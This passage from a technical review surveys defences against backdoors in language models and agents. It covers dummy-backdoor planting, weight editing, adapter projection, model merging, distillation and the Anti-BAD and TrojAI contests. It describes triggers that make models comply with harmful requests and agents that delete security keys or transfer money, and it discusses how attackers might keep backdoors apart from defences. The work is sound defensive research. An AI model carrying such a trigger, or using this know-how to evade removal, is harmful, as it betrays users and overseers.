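The method's success depends heavily on the planted outputs and the number of planted triggers. When Kim and Lee used ordinary sentences as the outputs, the ASR on a 7-billion-parameter model was between 11% and 80%, compared with less than 4% for random words. On a model with 1.7 billion parameters, one planted trigger failed against the sentence-structure attack, while two or four worked. With six, the ASR for a rare-word attack was 79%, up from 7% with no defence. Kim and Lee suggest that too many planted triggers teach the model to respond to anything odd in a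 request with an odd answer.

The table summarises the main results and the study *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026).

| Method | What the defender plants | What the defender needs | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* | One trigger with the attacker's presumed aim | Knowledge of that aim | 55–93% | 0–7.1% |
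| Li and colleagues | Nothing; learns a soft prompt | At least the first token of the malicious output | About 100% | 0–0.34% |
| Lin and colleagues | Two triggers with one neutral phrase | Clean examples of the task | 88–100% | 0–9.2% |
| Kim and Lee | Four triggers with random words | Control of training; 128 clean examples | 7–96% | 0–3.7% |
| Huang and colleagues | One trigger with a different action | Examples of agent tasks | About 100% | Below 5% in 35 of 40 runs |

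### Evidence for shared pathways

The usual explanation for these results is that different backdoors share some internal mechanisms. To comply with a harmful request, a model has to suppress its tendency to refuse, whatever the trigger looks like. If two triggers suppress it through the same mechanism, disabling one may disable the other.

To test this, *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* measures how each trigger changes the model's internal activity. The researchers ran 50 requests with and without the trigger, then averaged the differences in activations to get a direction for each layer. They compared the directions for two triggers using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. In the middle and later layers, the similarity was 0.8 to 1.0 for triggers of the same type, such as two literary styles, and 0.6 to 0.8 when one trigger was a word and the other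 a style.

The similarity might only arise because both triggers lead to similar answers. To check, the researchers compared the triggers with an adversarial suffix, a string found by optimisation that makes a model comply without any backdoor. For 16 requests, the suffix and the two triggers produced nearly the same answers, yet the two triggers' effects resembled each other more than either resembled the suffix's. This is reasonable evidence against this explanation, though it comes from few examples. A bigger problem is that the models had learned both backdoors in the same training run. An attacker's backdoor would be planted earlier and separately, so it might not use the same pathway as the defender's.

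Lin and colleagues found signs that planting creates some of the overlap by shifting the attacker's backdoor onto the pathway the new ones use. They disabled individual attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text) by making them attend to all earlier positions equally. Before planting, the attacker's backdoor in one model depended most on layer 18, and disabling a head there reduced its success by about 40%. After they planted two new triggers, all three backdoors depended most on layer 4, and disabling one head reduced the success of the attacker's backdoor by about 94%.

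They also show that the triggers form one cluster in the last layer, but this is weaker evidence. After the defender plants a known trigger, the attacker's trigger tends to produce the defender's phrase, and the last layer determines the next word, so the representations there would have to be similar.

Kim and Lee measured how much of a planted trigger's effect on the last layer lies in the two main directions of the attacker's trigger. The average was 30% when the attacker wanted rude answers and 38% when the attacker wanted refusals, compared with 0.1% or less for random directions. But a harmless nonsense word, "zxfv", overlapped with the rare-word trigger about as much as the planted triggers did (for rude answers, 47% against 43%). For attacks that use a word or a short sentence, much of the overlap may therefore come from inserting any text. For attacks that rewrite the whole request,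 the planted triggers overlapped clearly more than a harmless rewrite did.

If backdoors share weights, a defender could also plant backdoors in several copies of the model, compare the copies to find the shared weights, and suppress them directly, as another 2026 method does.

### Which backdoors disappear together

In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) mapped how removing one backdoor affects others in six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. Each model had eight backdoors, each with a different effect: switching the output to French, switching it to German, making it positive, making it negative, putting it in all capitals, putting it in all lower case, writing "MY NAME IS BOB" or writing "MY NAME IS ALICE". Every trigger was a series of three unusual words. They removed one backdoor at a time by training the model on ordinary text in which 1% of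 the passages contained that backdoor's trigger but continued normally.

In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, removing the German backdoor or either of the letter-case backdoors also suppressed the French one. Removing "BOB" left the French backdoor almost intact. The two fixed sentences were the hardest to remove indirectly, and still appeared nearly every time after any other kind of backdoor was removed. Training on the same kind of text without triggers had no effect on any of the eight backdoors, so simple forgetting doesn't explain the results.

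To explain the pattern, Bouger and colleagues compare how two removals change the model's response to the same trigger. They measure how far the output of each attention head and each other component moves during a removal, then add up the differences between the two lists. Suppose that a model has three components and that removing the French backdoor moves them by 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3 on inputs with the French trigger. If removing the German backdoor moves them by 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, the distance between the two removals is 0.2. If removing "BOB" moves them by 0.1, 0.5 and 0.1, the distance is 1.1. (These figures are invented.)

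In the real models, a backdoor usually survived until this distance fell below some threshold, then quickly stopped working. The rank correlation between the distance and the remaining ASR was between 0.88 and 0.95 for the Llama and Qwen models. This doesn't prove that similar changes cause the suppression, because a model that has stopped switching to French for any reason will have activity on the French trigger that resembles that of a model trained not to switch.

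The method also worked across training stages. One model's makers had planted the French and German backdoors during pretraining, and Bouger and colleagues added the lower-case backdoor later. Removing either of the first two removed the other, and removing the lower-case backdoor weakened both. This is encouraging for someone who downloads a model, since an attacker may have planted a backdoor long before the defender adds one. But the triggers all had the same form, and Bouger and colleagues acknowledge that the models may partly have learned to ignore any series of three strange words.

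The attacker's aim matters as well. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* includes a test in which the planted backdoor made the model say "You are stupid" while the unknown one made it comply with harmful requests. Removing the planted backdoor left the unknown one with an ASR of 48%, 62% and 84% in the three models. But the backdoors for French and capital letters also had different aims, and they did disappear together, possibly because both change the form of a text the model would have written anyway, whereas an insult and a harmful answer have little in common. There is no known rule for predicting whether a new pair of backdoors will disappear together.

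### Results for agents

Huang and colleagues ran the broadest test, with 115 experiments using one 8-billion-parameter model on AgentDyn, a set of simulated office, banking and everyday tasks. Each trigger was the user's location, a range of internet addresses, the language of the request or a formal tone. The malicious actions included deleting security keys, transferring money and emailing outsiders. The defender knew neither the trigger nor the action, and planted a backdoor with a different trigger and action.

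Planting the second backdoor, without then removing it, erased about 56% of the original ones. About 15% persisted and 10% partly survived. The other 19% were rerouted, so the attacker's trigger now set off the defender's action. (The paper gives the last three figures without a percent sign, but together with the 56% they add up to 100.) A defender who stopped here might have a model that no longer performs the attacker's action but still reacts to the attacker's trigger.

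In the second step, Huang and colleagues tried two ways of training the model to behave properly when the planted trigger appeared. When the model learned to ignore the trigger and continue the user's task, the original backdoor's ASR fell below 5% in 21 of 22 runs. When it learned to say that it had seen a trigger and decline the malicious action, the ASR fell below 5% in 14 of 18 runs. The samples are small, but teaching the model to ignore the trigger seems the better choice. Both results include the effect of planting the trigger, which often erases the original backdoor by itself.

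When the two triggers were of the same type, such as two cities, the original backdoor never persisted after the known trigger was planted. The experiment's design may partly explain this. The researchers trained the model to write a set phrase before acting, such as "Magic location detected!", and all triggers of one type shared the same phrase. A real attacker would be unlikely to add such a phrase, let alone the same one as the defender.

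The agent results also seem to conflict with the failed test on insults and harmful requests, because the two backdoors in the agent experiments always triggered different actions. But in every case the agent interrupted the user's task to make a tool call that nobody asked for, so the actions may have been more alike inside the model than their consequences suggest.

### Whether an attacker could keep the pathways apart

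An attacker who expects this defence could try to build a backdoor that shares as little as possible with the ones defenders are likely to plant. Bouger and colleagues warn that attackers could use their distance measure to design one. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* argues that this would be difficult because the defender plants the dummy only after the attacker has delivered the model, but leaves the question to future work. If planting a dummy does move older backdoors onto a new pathway, the attacker would need a backdoor that resists being moved, which is harder than making one that starts out separate.

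Lin and colleagues tested an attack they call adaptive, in which the model first writes a refusal and then the harmful answer. Their method reduced the attack success rate to zero, but two of the four rival methods did the same on one of the two models, and the test had only 26 examples. The attacker changed only where the harmful text appears and did not try to separate the pathways.

The experiments suggest simpler options for an attacker, such as choosing an unusual aim that the defender won't think to imitate. The defender could respond by planting backdoors with many different aims, but Kim and Lee's result with six triggers shows that planting more can backfire.

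An attacker can also plant several backdoors at once. When Huang and colleagues put two to four in the same agent, the defender planting a new one erased only 36% of them, compared with 56% for single backdoors. Planting a new one and then removing it still brought the ASR below 5% in 19 of 21 cases. In a further test, they assumed that the defender had discovered one of the attacker's triggers and trained the model to ignore it. This removed 52 of 60 other backdoors in the same models. Removing the internet-address backdoor helped least against the others.

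### How a defender could check the result

The defender can easily check that the planted trigger no longer works, but this is weak evidence that the attacker's has stopped working too. In the test with insults and harmful requests, the planted trigger's ASR fell to 2% or less in all three models, while the attacker's still worked about half the time or more.

Looking inside the model doesn't solve the problem either. Computing Bouger and colleagues' distance requires the unknown trigger and a model from which someone has already removed it. Huang and colleagues estimated which words each layer makes the model more likely to write. In a repaired agent that behaved normally on the original trigger, they still found traces of the backdoor in the intermediate layers, much like the dormant backdoors in repaired image classifiers. But they had to give the model the original trigger to find these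 traces. Before the repair, words related to the trigger were also prominent when the agent saw a harmless internet address, so a defender could not use such words to identify which input is the trigger.

A more practical check would be for the defender to plant several backdoors with different triggers and aims, train the model to ignore only one, and see whether the others disappear. If they survive, the removal is too narrow. If they disappear, that is encouraging only for backdoors that resemble them, and the attacker's backdoor may be harder to remove because it is older. Running the check on a copy of the model would be safer, since any planted backdoor that survives wouldn't end up in the version people use.

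## Experiments on language models: editing, merging and adversarially retraining the weights

Planting a known trigger and removing it helps only if the attacker's backdoor uses some of the same internal pathways. A defender can also act on those pathways directly, by training the model to withstand internal disturbances, suppressing the weights that seem to carry the backdoor, or averaging the model's weights with another model's. Most of these methods don't require knowing the trigger, but each needs something else, such as a clean base model or a correct guess about the attacker's aim.

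### Training against disturbances inside the model

In Sleeper Agents, adversarial training sometimes backfired because the testers were searching for bad prompts and found the wrong ones. It is easier to search over the model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer passes on, because gradient descent can adjust them by any amount, whereas it can't change a word slightly.

BEEAR, a method from 2024, uses such a search to find a stand-in for the unknown trigger. The defender collects harmful requests *x*ᵢ and the refusals *y*ᵢ that the model should give, then alternates between two steps. The first freezes the weights and looks for a disturbance δ that makes the model comply when added to the activations at a chosen layer. The second freezes δ and fine-tunes the model to refuse anyway. In simplified form, the defender solves

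min over θ of max over δ of (1/*n*) Σ *L*(*f*_θ(*x*ᵢ; δ), *y*ᵢ)

where θ stands for the weights, *f*_θ(*x*ᵢ; δ) is the disturbed model's answer and *L* measures how far it is from the refusal. The second step also includes ordinary requests, to preserve utility. As in I-BAU, the image method with a similar objective, one δ has to work for every input, but BEEAR adds it to activations and not to pixels. The defender needs to know roughly what the backdoor does, because the search needs a bad behaviour to aim for.

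Latent adversarial training is a broader version of the idea. It typically gives each prompt its own disturbance, with a cap on the disturbance's size. In some variants the disturbance steers the model towards a particular bad answer, while in others it only steers the model away from the right one, which means the defender doesn't have to guess the attacker's aim. Either way, the training covers the real trigger only if the trigger changes the activations in much the same way as a disturbance that the search can find.

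Chen, Sun and colleagues, in *Lethe*, tested BEEAR against their own method. One attack made chat models give harmful answers when certain topics came up over several turns. After BEEAR was applied, the attack success rate (ASR) was 13% on GPT2-XL, down from 65%, and 8% on Llama-2. BEEAR was much less reliable on classification tasks, for which it was not designed. When Llama-2 sorted tweets by emotion, the remaining ASR was 3.7% for one attack and 83.4% for another, whose backdoor needed several trigger words in different parts of the prompt. BEEAR may have done badly on the second attack because a single disturbance is a poor substitute for a trigger spread across the prompt.

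*CROW* (2024) avoids guessing the aim by assuming that activations change smoothly from layer to layer in a healthy model, and that a trigger disrupts this. The defender fine-tunes on a small clean dataset to minimise

ordinary loss + α × average of (1 − cos(*h*ₗ, *h*ₗ₋₁))

where *h*ₗ is the activations after layer *l* and cos is the cosine similarity. During training, the method disturbs the input in the way that makes the layers least consistent, so that the model learns to damp such disruptions.

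CROW did poorly in two later comparisons, both by researchers proposing other methods. In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) found that it reduced the average ASR only from 65.2% to 44.6% across five models. In *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference*, Li and Kim (2026) found that it worked fairly well on some backdoors and hardly at all on others. They also point out that an attacker can hide signals such as inconsistency between layers while planting the backdoor.

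### Comparing deliberately poisoned copies

Li and Kim tried to find and suppress the weights that backdoors generally use. They first investigated where one backdoor was stored in a 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model. Each block of such a model has an attention part and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position in the text separately. The backdoor disappeared when they undid the changes that poisoning had made to the MLPs, but still worked when they undid the changes to the attention parts.

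But the backdoor wasn't in any particular MLP. It survived until the researchers restored at least twelve consecutive blocks, and it still worked after they shuffled the poisoned changes between blocks. Lamparth and Reuel (2023), in *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms Of Backdoored Language Models*, had found that early MLPs mattered most in much smaller models. A defender who edits only the early layers of a larger model may therefore leave a working backdoor in the later ones.

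The repair works as follows:

1. Take six small sets of clean instructions. For each set, invent a trigger and a bad response, such as "PurpleWolf" and an insult, and make a poisoned version of the set.
2. Fine-tune one copy of the suspect model on the clean and poisoned examples together, and a control copy on the clean examples alone.
3. Subtract the control's weights from the poisoned copy's. Both copies started with the attacker's backdoor and saw the same clean data, so these should largely cancel, leaving the effect of the new poison.
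4. Score every channel (the group of weights belonging to one MLP neuron) by how much the new poison changed it and how similar the changes were across the six pairs.
5. Reset the highest-scoring channels to random values and fine-tune the model on about 200 clean examples.

If Δᵢ is the change to a channel in pair *i*, the score is

average length of Δᵢ + 0.01 × average of max(0, cos(Δᵢ, Δₖ)) over all pairs *i* and *k*

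In an invented example, one channel's changes have an average length of 0.020 and an average cosine of 0.9, while another's have an average length of 0.024 and an average cosine of 0.1. Their scores are 0.029 and 0.025, so the first channel ranks higher even though it changed less.

The table shows the ASR averaged over five attacks, whose triggers ranged from a single word to several words or a topic. In the first task the trigger made the model's answers negative or abusive, and in the second it made the model refuse harmless requests. The averages are calculated from the paper's results for each attack, and a few of the averages printed in the paper don't match those results.

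| Task and model size | No defence | Fine-tuning | CROW | Li and Kim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, 7 billion | 28.2% | 29.2% | 8.7% | 2.1% |
| Sentiment, 13 billion | 52.4% | 52.2% | 24.5% | 3.2% |
| Refusal, 7 billion | 82.0% | 82.7% | 51.4% | 6.7% |
| Refusal, 13 billion | 87.7% | 87.8% | 68.4% | 26.5% |

The method reset 3% of the MLP channels in the smaller model and 8% in the larger one. When the backdoor was in a low-rank adapter and the defender could change only the adapter, the remaining ASR was between 0.9% and 12.9%, but the method had to delete 35% to 40% of the adapter's MLP changes.

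Li and Kim measured utility after one of the attacks. After repair, average scores on eight tests of reading and common sense were close to those of a model that had never been attacked. On a test of school mathematics, the clean 7-billion-parameter model scored 23.0%. The attack lowered the score to 13.6%, and the repair raised it to 17.6%, recovering less than half of the loss. Repairing only the adapter brought the score back to 20.9%.

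The explanation that backdoors share a "signature" is less well supported than the results. In one test, ranking channels only by the size of their changes reduced the ASR from 100% to 10.3%, about the same as the 10.7% achieved with the full score. Ranking them only by similarity left it at 77%. The similarity term slightly improved utility but did not help remove the backdoor. Using several pairs did help, reducing the remaining ASR in the same test from 40.9% with one pair to 10.7% with six.

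The method doesn't need a clean reference model or knowledge of the attacker's aim, but the backdoors it plants all resemble familiar ones, with a trigger word and a fixed bad response. An attacker's backdoor that relied on quite different channels would presumably survive.

### Suppressing a few neurons

DeCNIP, the method of Li, Han and colleagues, changes only about 0.1% of a model's neurons. It assumes that the attacker wants to bypass refusals. The researchers had seen real triggers make a model react to harmful requests much as it does to harmless ones, so the defender uses gradients to search for a three-token string with the same effect. The defender then compares each MLP neuron's average activation with and without the string, and shrinks the weights of neurons whose activation rises sharply or changes sign.

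Across five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and four attacks, two of which edit the weights directly, the average attack success rate fell from 65.2% to 2.9%. On a 70-billion-parameter model, the rate fell from 56.5% to 7.3%. The repaired models kept about 97% of their performance on tests of conversation, coding and everyday instructions, but shrinking the weights too far ruined performance on these tests.

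The strings the search found looked nothing like the real triggers but worked about as often. This may be partly because these backdoors also responded to inexact triggers. In a Llama-2 model whose trigger was "BadMagic", the word "Magic" alone worked in 36% of cases, compared with 70% for the full trigger. The backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted mostly did not respond to inexact triggers, so finding strings that activate them might be harder.

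DeCNIP keeps a string only if it works often enough. The researchers set this threshold at 90% of the real trigger's success rate, which a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't calculate. Finding such a string also wouldn't prove that a model has a backdoor, because the search adapts a technique for making ordinary models comply with harmful requests. A backdoor that inserts security flaws into code may not involve refusals, and the method would then be searching for the wrong behaviour.

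Some methods require information about the trigger. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) reports that a backdoor can be represented as a single direction in the model's activations, but that it overlaps with the direction that produces refusals, so deleting it entirely makes the model less safe. The paper's method, NEEDLE, removes only the part that doesn't overlap. It had the lowest attack success rate of the methods compared across six attacks and two model families, and it completely removed a backdoor that inserted code.

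In *Curvature-Guided Module Localization for Low-Rank Detoxification of Backdoored Large Language Models*, Raftari, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026) repair the parts of a model most responsible for its backdoor. To find them, they swap activations between runs to see which parts carry the trigger's effect, and use the curvature of the loss to estimate how much changes to particular weights matter. They then apply a low-rank repair to the most influential parts. They report a substantial reduction in malicious responses, but tested only one model, with a billion parameters.

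### Removing directions from an adapter

A low-rank adapter gives the defender much less to search than a whole model does. It changes each weight matrix by adding the product of two thin matrices, *BA*. This product often has a rank of only eight, so the adapter can change that matrix's output in only eight independent directions. If the backdoor uses mainly one of them, the defender can remove that direction with a little algebra and no training.

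Fu and Gao (2026), in *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, tested this approach. They ran 12 instructions through the model with and without various endings, recorded how the adapter's output changed, and found the main direction *u* of those changes for each part of the model. The repair replaces *B* with

*B* − *u*(*u*ᵀ*B*)

which removes everything that points along *u*. For example, if *u* is (0.6, 0.8) and a column of *B* is (5, 0), the column's component along *u* is 3. Subtracting 3 × (0.6, 0.8) leaves (3.2, −2.4), which is at right angles to *u*.

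This took less than five seconds on the smallest model. It reduced the ASR to zero in six of seven model configurations, with models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Endings without the trigger also worked, including polite phrases such as "thank you". Fu and Gao argue that this works because an adapter amplifies almost any change in its input along the adapter's own strongest direction, which carried much of the backdoor in these poisoned adapters.

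But that also means the method removes the strongest direction of a harmless adapter. On a clean adapter that had learned to give short answers, it raised the average answer length from 56 characters to 119, close to the base model's 141. The method also fails if the backdoor is spread over several directions. On the seventh configuration, a 4-billion-parameter model called Spark, the original trigger still worked every time, and stopping it required shrinking the whole adapter by 70%. A trigger based on double negatives kept an ASR of 54% on a model where simpler triggers had been easy to remove.

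Fu and Gao then tested whether the backdoor was gone. They merged each repaired adapter into its base model and fine-tuned the result on five poisoned examples, much as Min and colleagues had done with image classifiers. After one pass through the examples, the backdoor worked 100% of the time in the repaired model and never in the clean base model. They also reproduced a two-sided projection that Li and Kim proposed later in 2026, which removes directions from both the adapter's input and its output. With this method, the ASR after one pass was still 92% or 97%, depending on the version. After two passes, even the clean base model had learned the backdoor, so only the first pass distinguishes a repaired model from a clean one.

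Deleting six of the eight directions on both sides prevented relearning in the first pass on two Qwen models, but not on an InternLM model. It also reduced the overall size of matrix *B* by about two-thirds. A defender willing to remove that much should consider deleting the whole adapter, which certainly removes a backdoor that exists only there.

Other methods try to separate harmful directions from useful ones by comparing them with something trusted:

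- *LoRA-Patch* (2026) compares the adapted model's refusal direction with the base model's. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, five backdoored adapters had shifted this direction much more than a clean adapter had. In Fu and Gao's tests the method reduced the ASR to zero, but the backdoor returned after one pass of retraining.
- *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) starts from the original adapter weights and fine-tunes them on a small clean dataset. It then removes those of the suspect adapter's main directions that differ sharply from the ones clean training produced.

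These comparisons help only if the reference is clean. If the base model had the same backdoor, its refusal direction might already be distorted, and a suspect adapter could look normal by comparison.

### Averaging the weights of two models

Averaging doesn't require the defender to locate the backdoor. Suppose that, for a certain harmful request, model A scores a refusal 4 points higher than a harmful answer, but A's trigger adds 6 points to the harmful answer, which then outscores the refusal by 2. Model B also scores the refusal 4 points higher, and A's trigger doesn't affect its scores.

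If the scores changed in proportion to the weights, a model with the average of A's and B's weights would still prefer the refusal by 4 points without the trigger, but the trigger would add only (6 + 0) / 2 = 3, so the refusal would win by 1 point. If B had its own backdoor with a different trigger, averaging would halve that one too, and neither would work. A stronger backdoor might survive averaging. A trigger that added 10 points in A would still add 5, and the defender would need to average in a third model to reduce that to 3.3.

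Real networks aren't this simple, but the approximation is often reasonable for models fine-tuned from the same base. Averaging two models trained separately from scratch usually produces nonsense, because they store the same features in different neurons. The models a defender can merge therefore tend to share a base, and if that base had the backdoor, both models react to the trigger and the average effect is (6 + 6) / 2 = 6. Merging can weaken a backdoor only if the models don't share it, so it also fails if their makers fine-tuned them on the same poisoned dataset.

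Merging can also spread a backdoor from one contributor into an otherwise good model. *From Parameters to Feature Space* (2026) treats the merged model as the one to repair.

Lethe, the method of Chen and colleagues, is designed for a user who pays an outside firm to fine-tune a model. The user still has the clean base model and the training data, but not the computing power to train on all of it. The user trains a low-rank adapter for the base model on 5% to 10% of the data, adds it to the base to get a clean model, and merges this with the model the firm returned. The merged weights are

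[sin((1 − *t*)φ) / sin φ] × suspect weights + [sin(*t*φ) / sin φ] × clean weights

where *t* sets the clean model's share and φ is the angle between the two sets of weights. When φ is small, as one would expect for two models with the same base, this is almost the same as a plain weighted average.

Training the suspect model itself with a low-rank adapter would use similar resources, but Luong and Chen (2026) found that this does little to remove backdoors. The updates are too weak compared with the existing weights and partly overlap with the directions that respond to the trigger. Merging instead shrinks the attacker's changes directly.

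Lethe also adds dictionary definitions of keywords to the prompt, to draw the model's attention away from the trigger.

The table averages Chen and colleagues' results for three models (GPT2-XL, Llama-2 and DeepSeek-R1) on two classification tasks. The first attack needs several trigger words together, and the other four target the weights.

| Defence | ASR, combined trigger | ASR, four weight attacks | Clean accuracy, four weight attacks |
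|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.8% | 87.0% | 76.1% |
| Fine-tuning | 84.5% | 11.9% | 90.1% |
| BEEAR | 37.7% | 9.8% | – |
| Lethe | 3.6% | 2.2% | 81.5% |

Lethe worked far better than fine-tuning against the combined trigger. The choice is less clear for the other attacks, which had also reduced the models' ordinary accuracy. Fine-tuning restored more of that accuracy than Lethe did but left a somewhat higher ASR. When the models generated text, Lethe left an ASR of 8% to 16% for the multi-turn chat attack and less than 4% for two others.

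A user who hired the firm has what Lethe requires, but someone who downloads a finished model may know its base model but have none of its training data. Chen and colleagues found that synthetic data worked about as well. Merging is worthwhile only if the merged model is better than the small clean model, which the user could keep instead.

### Training a new model on the old one's answers

In distillation, a "student" model is trained to imitate a "teacher", which here is the suspect model. If the student starts from a clean base and is trained only on the teacher's answers to trusted prompts, it inherits none of the attacker's weights. Its training data should also contain no examples of the triggered behaviour, as long as no prompt contains the trigger.

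There is little evidence for this. Chen and colleagues tested attention distillation, the method used to repair image classifiers, and it left an average attack success rate of 31% on the same classification tasks. But their student was the backdoored model itself, so the result is weak evidence about how a fresh student would do.

The phantom transfer experiments are more relevant, and discouraging. Models trained on a biased teacher's filtered answers picked up its attitude. This happened even when the teacher and student came from different model families, so the attitude must have passed through the text, not through shared weights. A fresh student may therefore avoid a backdoor that depends on a rare trigger but still inherit a bias that affects the teacher's ordinary answers.

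## Contests in which defenders did not know the trigger

Researchers who propose a repair usually plant the backdoors they test it on. They know the trigger, so they can measure the attack success rate (ASR) while they adjust the method, which someone who has downloaded a suspect model can't do.

In a contest, the organisers plant the backdoors and entrants try to remove them. The entrants can't pick attacks that suit their method, and they each run their own method, so nobody has to guess the right settings for a rival's method.

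### The Anti-BAD Challenge

The Anti-BAD Challenge (2026) was part of SaTML, an IEEE conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. Entrants received backdoored language models and had to make them answer properly again. The challenge's *Tasks and Application Scenarios* states that entrants would have no training data, no information about the backdoors and no clean version of the model. The three tracks, with two tasks each, were English text generation, English classification, and classification in more than 35 languages. According to the *Call for Participation*, the organisers poisoned each model by a different, undisclosed method.

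For every task, entrants received three backdoored models with the same architecture, such as Llama or Qwen. The baseline defence in the Anti-BAD Challenge's *Starter Kit* averages the three models' weights. In the final phase, a method had to finish within 24 hours on a single A100 data-centre graphics processor, which ruled out repairs that needed very large amounts of computation.

The entrants were better off than most people who download a model, because they had three related models with different backdoors, and a downloader often has only one. This matters especially for the baseline, because Li, Arora and colleagues (2025) point out in *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks via Module Switching* that weight averaging works less well with fewer models. Entrants also had examples of the triggers, because they had to submit answers to triggered inputs, although the test inputs came without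 correct answers. They could have compared the three models' answers to each input, since a trigger planted in one model would probably not affect the other two. In the *Competition Rules*, the Anti-BAD Challenge's organisers asked for methods that emphasise analysing the weights, but the scores depended only on the answers.

### How the scoring works

The score for each task is the geometric mean of utility and backdoor mitigation:

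score = √(utility × mitigation)

Suppose a repaired model answers 90% of ordinary inputs correctly and has an ASR of 8%. If mitigation means 100% minus the ASR, it is 92%, and the score is the geometric mean, √(0.90 × 0.92) = 0.910, or 91.0 points. (The description of the tasks gives a different formula, utility minus ASR, which gives 82.) An ordinary average would also be 91, but the geometric mean is much lower when either utility or mitigation is poor. A model with an ASR of 0% that gets only 10% of ordinary inputs right would average 55, while its geometric mean would be 32.

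The same 91 points could also come from a model with an ASR of zero and a utility of 83%, or from one with perfect utility and an ASR of 17%. Squaring a task's score, as a fraction, gives the lowest possible value for both utility and one minus the ASR, so 91 points guarantee only that utility is at least 83% and the ASR is at most 17%.

### The results

The final ranking has nine teams. The table compares the winning team, AIST_ICT, with the baseline and with clean reference models, which the organisers trained without a backdoor. The overall score is the average of the six task scores.

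| Task | Winner | Weight averaging | Clean reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation 1 | 90.86 | 91.20 | 87.29 |
| Generation 2 | 92.43 | 92.87 | 89.44 |
| Classification 1 | 95.49 | 75.73 | 88.15 |
| Classification 2 | 95.83 | 75.20 | 91.86 |
| Multilingual 1 | 95.08 | 89.47 | 96.82 |
| Multilingual 2 | 76.21 | 62.44 | 71.14 |
| Overall | 90.98 | 81.15 | 87.45 |

Plain weight averaging did slightly better than the winner on both generation tasks. The winner gained most of its advantage on classification, where it led the baseline by about 20 points, and on the second multilingual task. The second- and third-place teams scored 87.07 and 86.76 overall, slightly below the clean reference.

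The winner's low score of 76.21 on the second multilingual task may have little to do with the trigger, because the task was hard even without a backdoor. The clean model scored only 71.14, so if its attack success rate was near zero, its utility must have been about 51%.

A repaired model that scores above the clean reference isn't necessarily safer than a clean one. Combining several models often improves their ordinary answers, which can raise the score enough to offset a backdoor that still works some of the time. The winner's scores imply an ASR of at most about 9% on the classification tasks, but are consistent with an ASR of up to 42% on the second multilingual task. A user who wants to know how often the trigger still works needs the ASR itself, which can't be calculated from the overall score of 90.98. Entrants submitted answers rather than repaired models, so the scores also don't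 measure whether traces of the backdoors remained in the weights.

The top three teams had to give the organisers their code and a detailed report on their methods, but the organisers keep the code private and the leaderboard lists only scores. The ranking therefore shows that it is possible to do much better than weight averaging on these classification models, but not which technique was responsible.

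### How TrojAI made and withheld its models

A much larger programme of contests began in 2019, when the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, announced TrojAI. "Trojan" is the programme's word for a backdoor. In the programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) describe a buyer who receives a finished model from an outside supplier and has to decide whether to trust it.

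The organisers trained 19,264 models for more than two dozen rounds and planted backdoors in about half of them. The models ranged from tiny malware detectors to language models with 9 billion parameters. Triggers included photo filters and coloured shapes on traffic signs. Another was a cross-shaped pattern of lava squares, for a program that moves through a grid while avoiding lava.

For each round, the organisers published some of the models for teams to develop their methods on and kept the rest on NIST servers. Teams sent in finished programs, which NIST ran on the withheld models without an internet connection. The programme wanted automatic tools, and teams with direct access to the withheld models might have found the triggers by hand. In later rounds, the organisers published fewer models, sometimes only one clean and one backdoored.

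The organisers also required the clean models to be highly accurate, because a detector might flag ordinary errors as signs of a backdoor. For the same reason, they trained the models to resist small, carefully chosen changes to their inputs. Where possible, they trained each model from scratch, since models fine-tuned from the same public original stay close to it, which makes a planted change easier to spot. Training large language models from scratch would have cost too much.

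The programme focused on detection for most of its duration, and trigger inversion was arguably the most successful approach. Detectors are usually judged by their AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model is scored as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The best trigger-inversion entries mostly scored above 0.9, and two reached 1.00 on language models, though that round had only 12 withheld models.

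### Repairs in TrojAI

TrojAI added rounds for repairs in its final year. They used a score called fidelity:

fidelity = (share of the original ASR removed) × (accuracy after repair / accuracy before repair)

In the airplane example from the beginning, the decent repair cut the ASR from 97% to 5% and clean accuracy from 93.2% to 91.5%. Its fidelity is (92/97) × (91.5/93.2) = 0.93. The repair that made the model label everything a frog scores 0.11, and doing nothing scores zero. For a model that never had a backdoor, the organisers set the first factor to 1, so only the loss of accuracy counts.

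Reese and colleagues group the methods by what they change. Some leave the weights alone and refuse suspicious inputs, which the report calls sample rejection. The company Peraton altered clean inputs and recorded how the model's outputs changed. Its program rejects a new input if the same alterations change the outputs very differently than they did for clean inputs. Input purification is meant to destroy the trigger but keep the input. A team at Boston University blurred images slightly because they thought triggers tend to contain fine detail.

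Model correction covers repairs that change the weights. Selective amnesia, for example, first retrains the model on clean images with random labels to erase both its original task and the backdoor. It then retrains the model on the task with a small set of correctly labelled images. Tele-LoRA trains a small network on language models with known backdoors. The network uses a new model's responses to harmless sentences to predict a low-rank adapter meant to suppress the backdoor.

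The report's short section on certified mitigation mentions randomised smoothing but contains no certified results from the contest. It calls for more methods with proofs because adaptive attackers can easily break most methods without them.

The most detailed results come from a method by the research institute SRI. It trains a second network to compare the model's internal activity on a new image with its activity on 300 reference images. The second network can either reject the image or correct the activity so that the model gives the right answer. The table compares these two versions with simple pruning in the image round.

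| Method | ASR after repair | Accuracy, backdoored models | Accuracy, clean models | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning | 24% | 71% | 51% | 0.52 |
| Rejecting suspicious images | 20% | 84% | 91% | 0.79 |
| Correcting internal activity | 7% | 96% | 98% | 0.97 |

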